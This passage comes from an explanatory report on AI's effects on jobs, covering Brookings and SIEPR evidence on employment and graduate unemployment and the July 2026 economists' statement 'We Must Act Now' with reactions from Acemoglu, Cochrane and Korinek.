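Brookings also gives a reason the stability may not last. About half of Claude chatbot use was for augmentation, but when businesses built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of the tasks were for replacement. Replacement could become more common as companies move from giving staff a chatbot to redesigning whole processes.

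Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reached a similar view in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review that draws on research up to July 2026. They judge that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

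These unemployment figures are poor evidence about entry-level hiring. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one is not counted in any occupation's rate. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. SIEPR thinks AI may be partly responsible, and finds a direct effect more plausible from 2024 onwards. The review used the November 2025 version of the payroll study, so it does not include the wider gap reported in August.

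A second, more sceptical analysis from Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, partly because researchers' measures give conflicting results. For example, several clerical occupations have high exposure scores, although people in them make little use of AI. Measures of exposure may also reflect other differences between jobs, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. This is a fair warning about the 2025 results, but the August 2026 version partly addresses it. The gap appears with five other measures of exposure and remains when the economists leave out technology firms.

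The August figures stop in June 2026. Stanford's public *Canaries dashboard* updates the main results monthly, so it should show fairly soon whether the gap is still growing.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, eighteen months after Jarow left Vox, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The first signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

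Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) includes the full text, which is a few sentences long. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

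The statement doesn't estimate job losses, claim that they have begun, mention basic income or propose any other policy. Its vague wording helped people as far apart as Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right agree to it. The long list of names therefore shows that many economists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that they expect mass unemployment. In a separate survey described in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most economists expected growth only a little faster than in the past. They thought millions of jobs could disappear if AI improved rapidly, which they considered unlikely but plausible.

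Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a notable signatory because he has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. His main concern is the direction of the technology. He argues that by pursuing machines with general human abilities, the industry is in effect planning to displace people from meaningful work, and he wants governments to redirect that effort.

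John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine and blamed such steering for destroying nuclear power. Korinek answers such objections by arguing that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so governments that wait for certainty will act too late.
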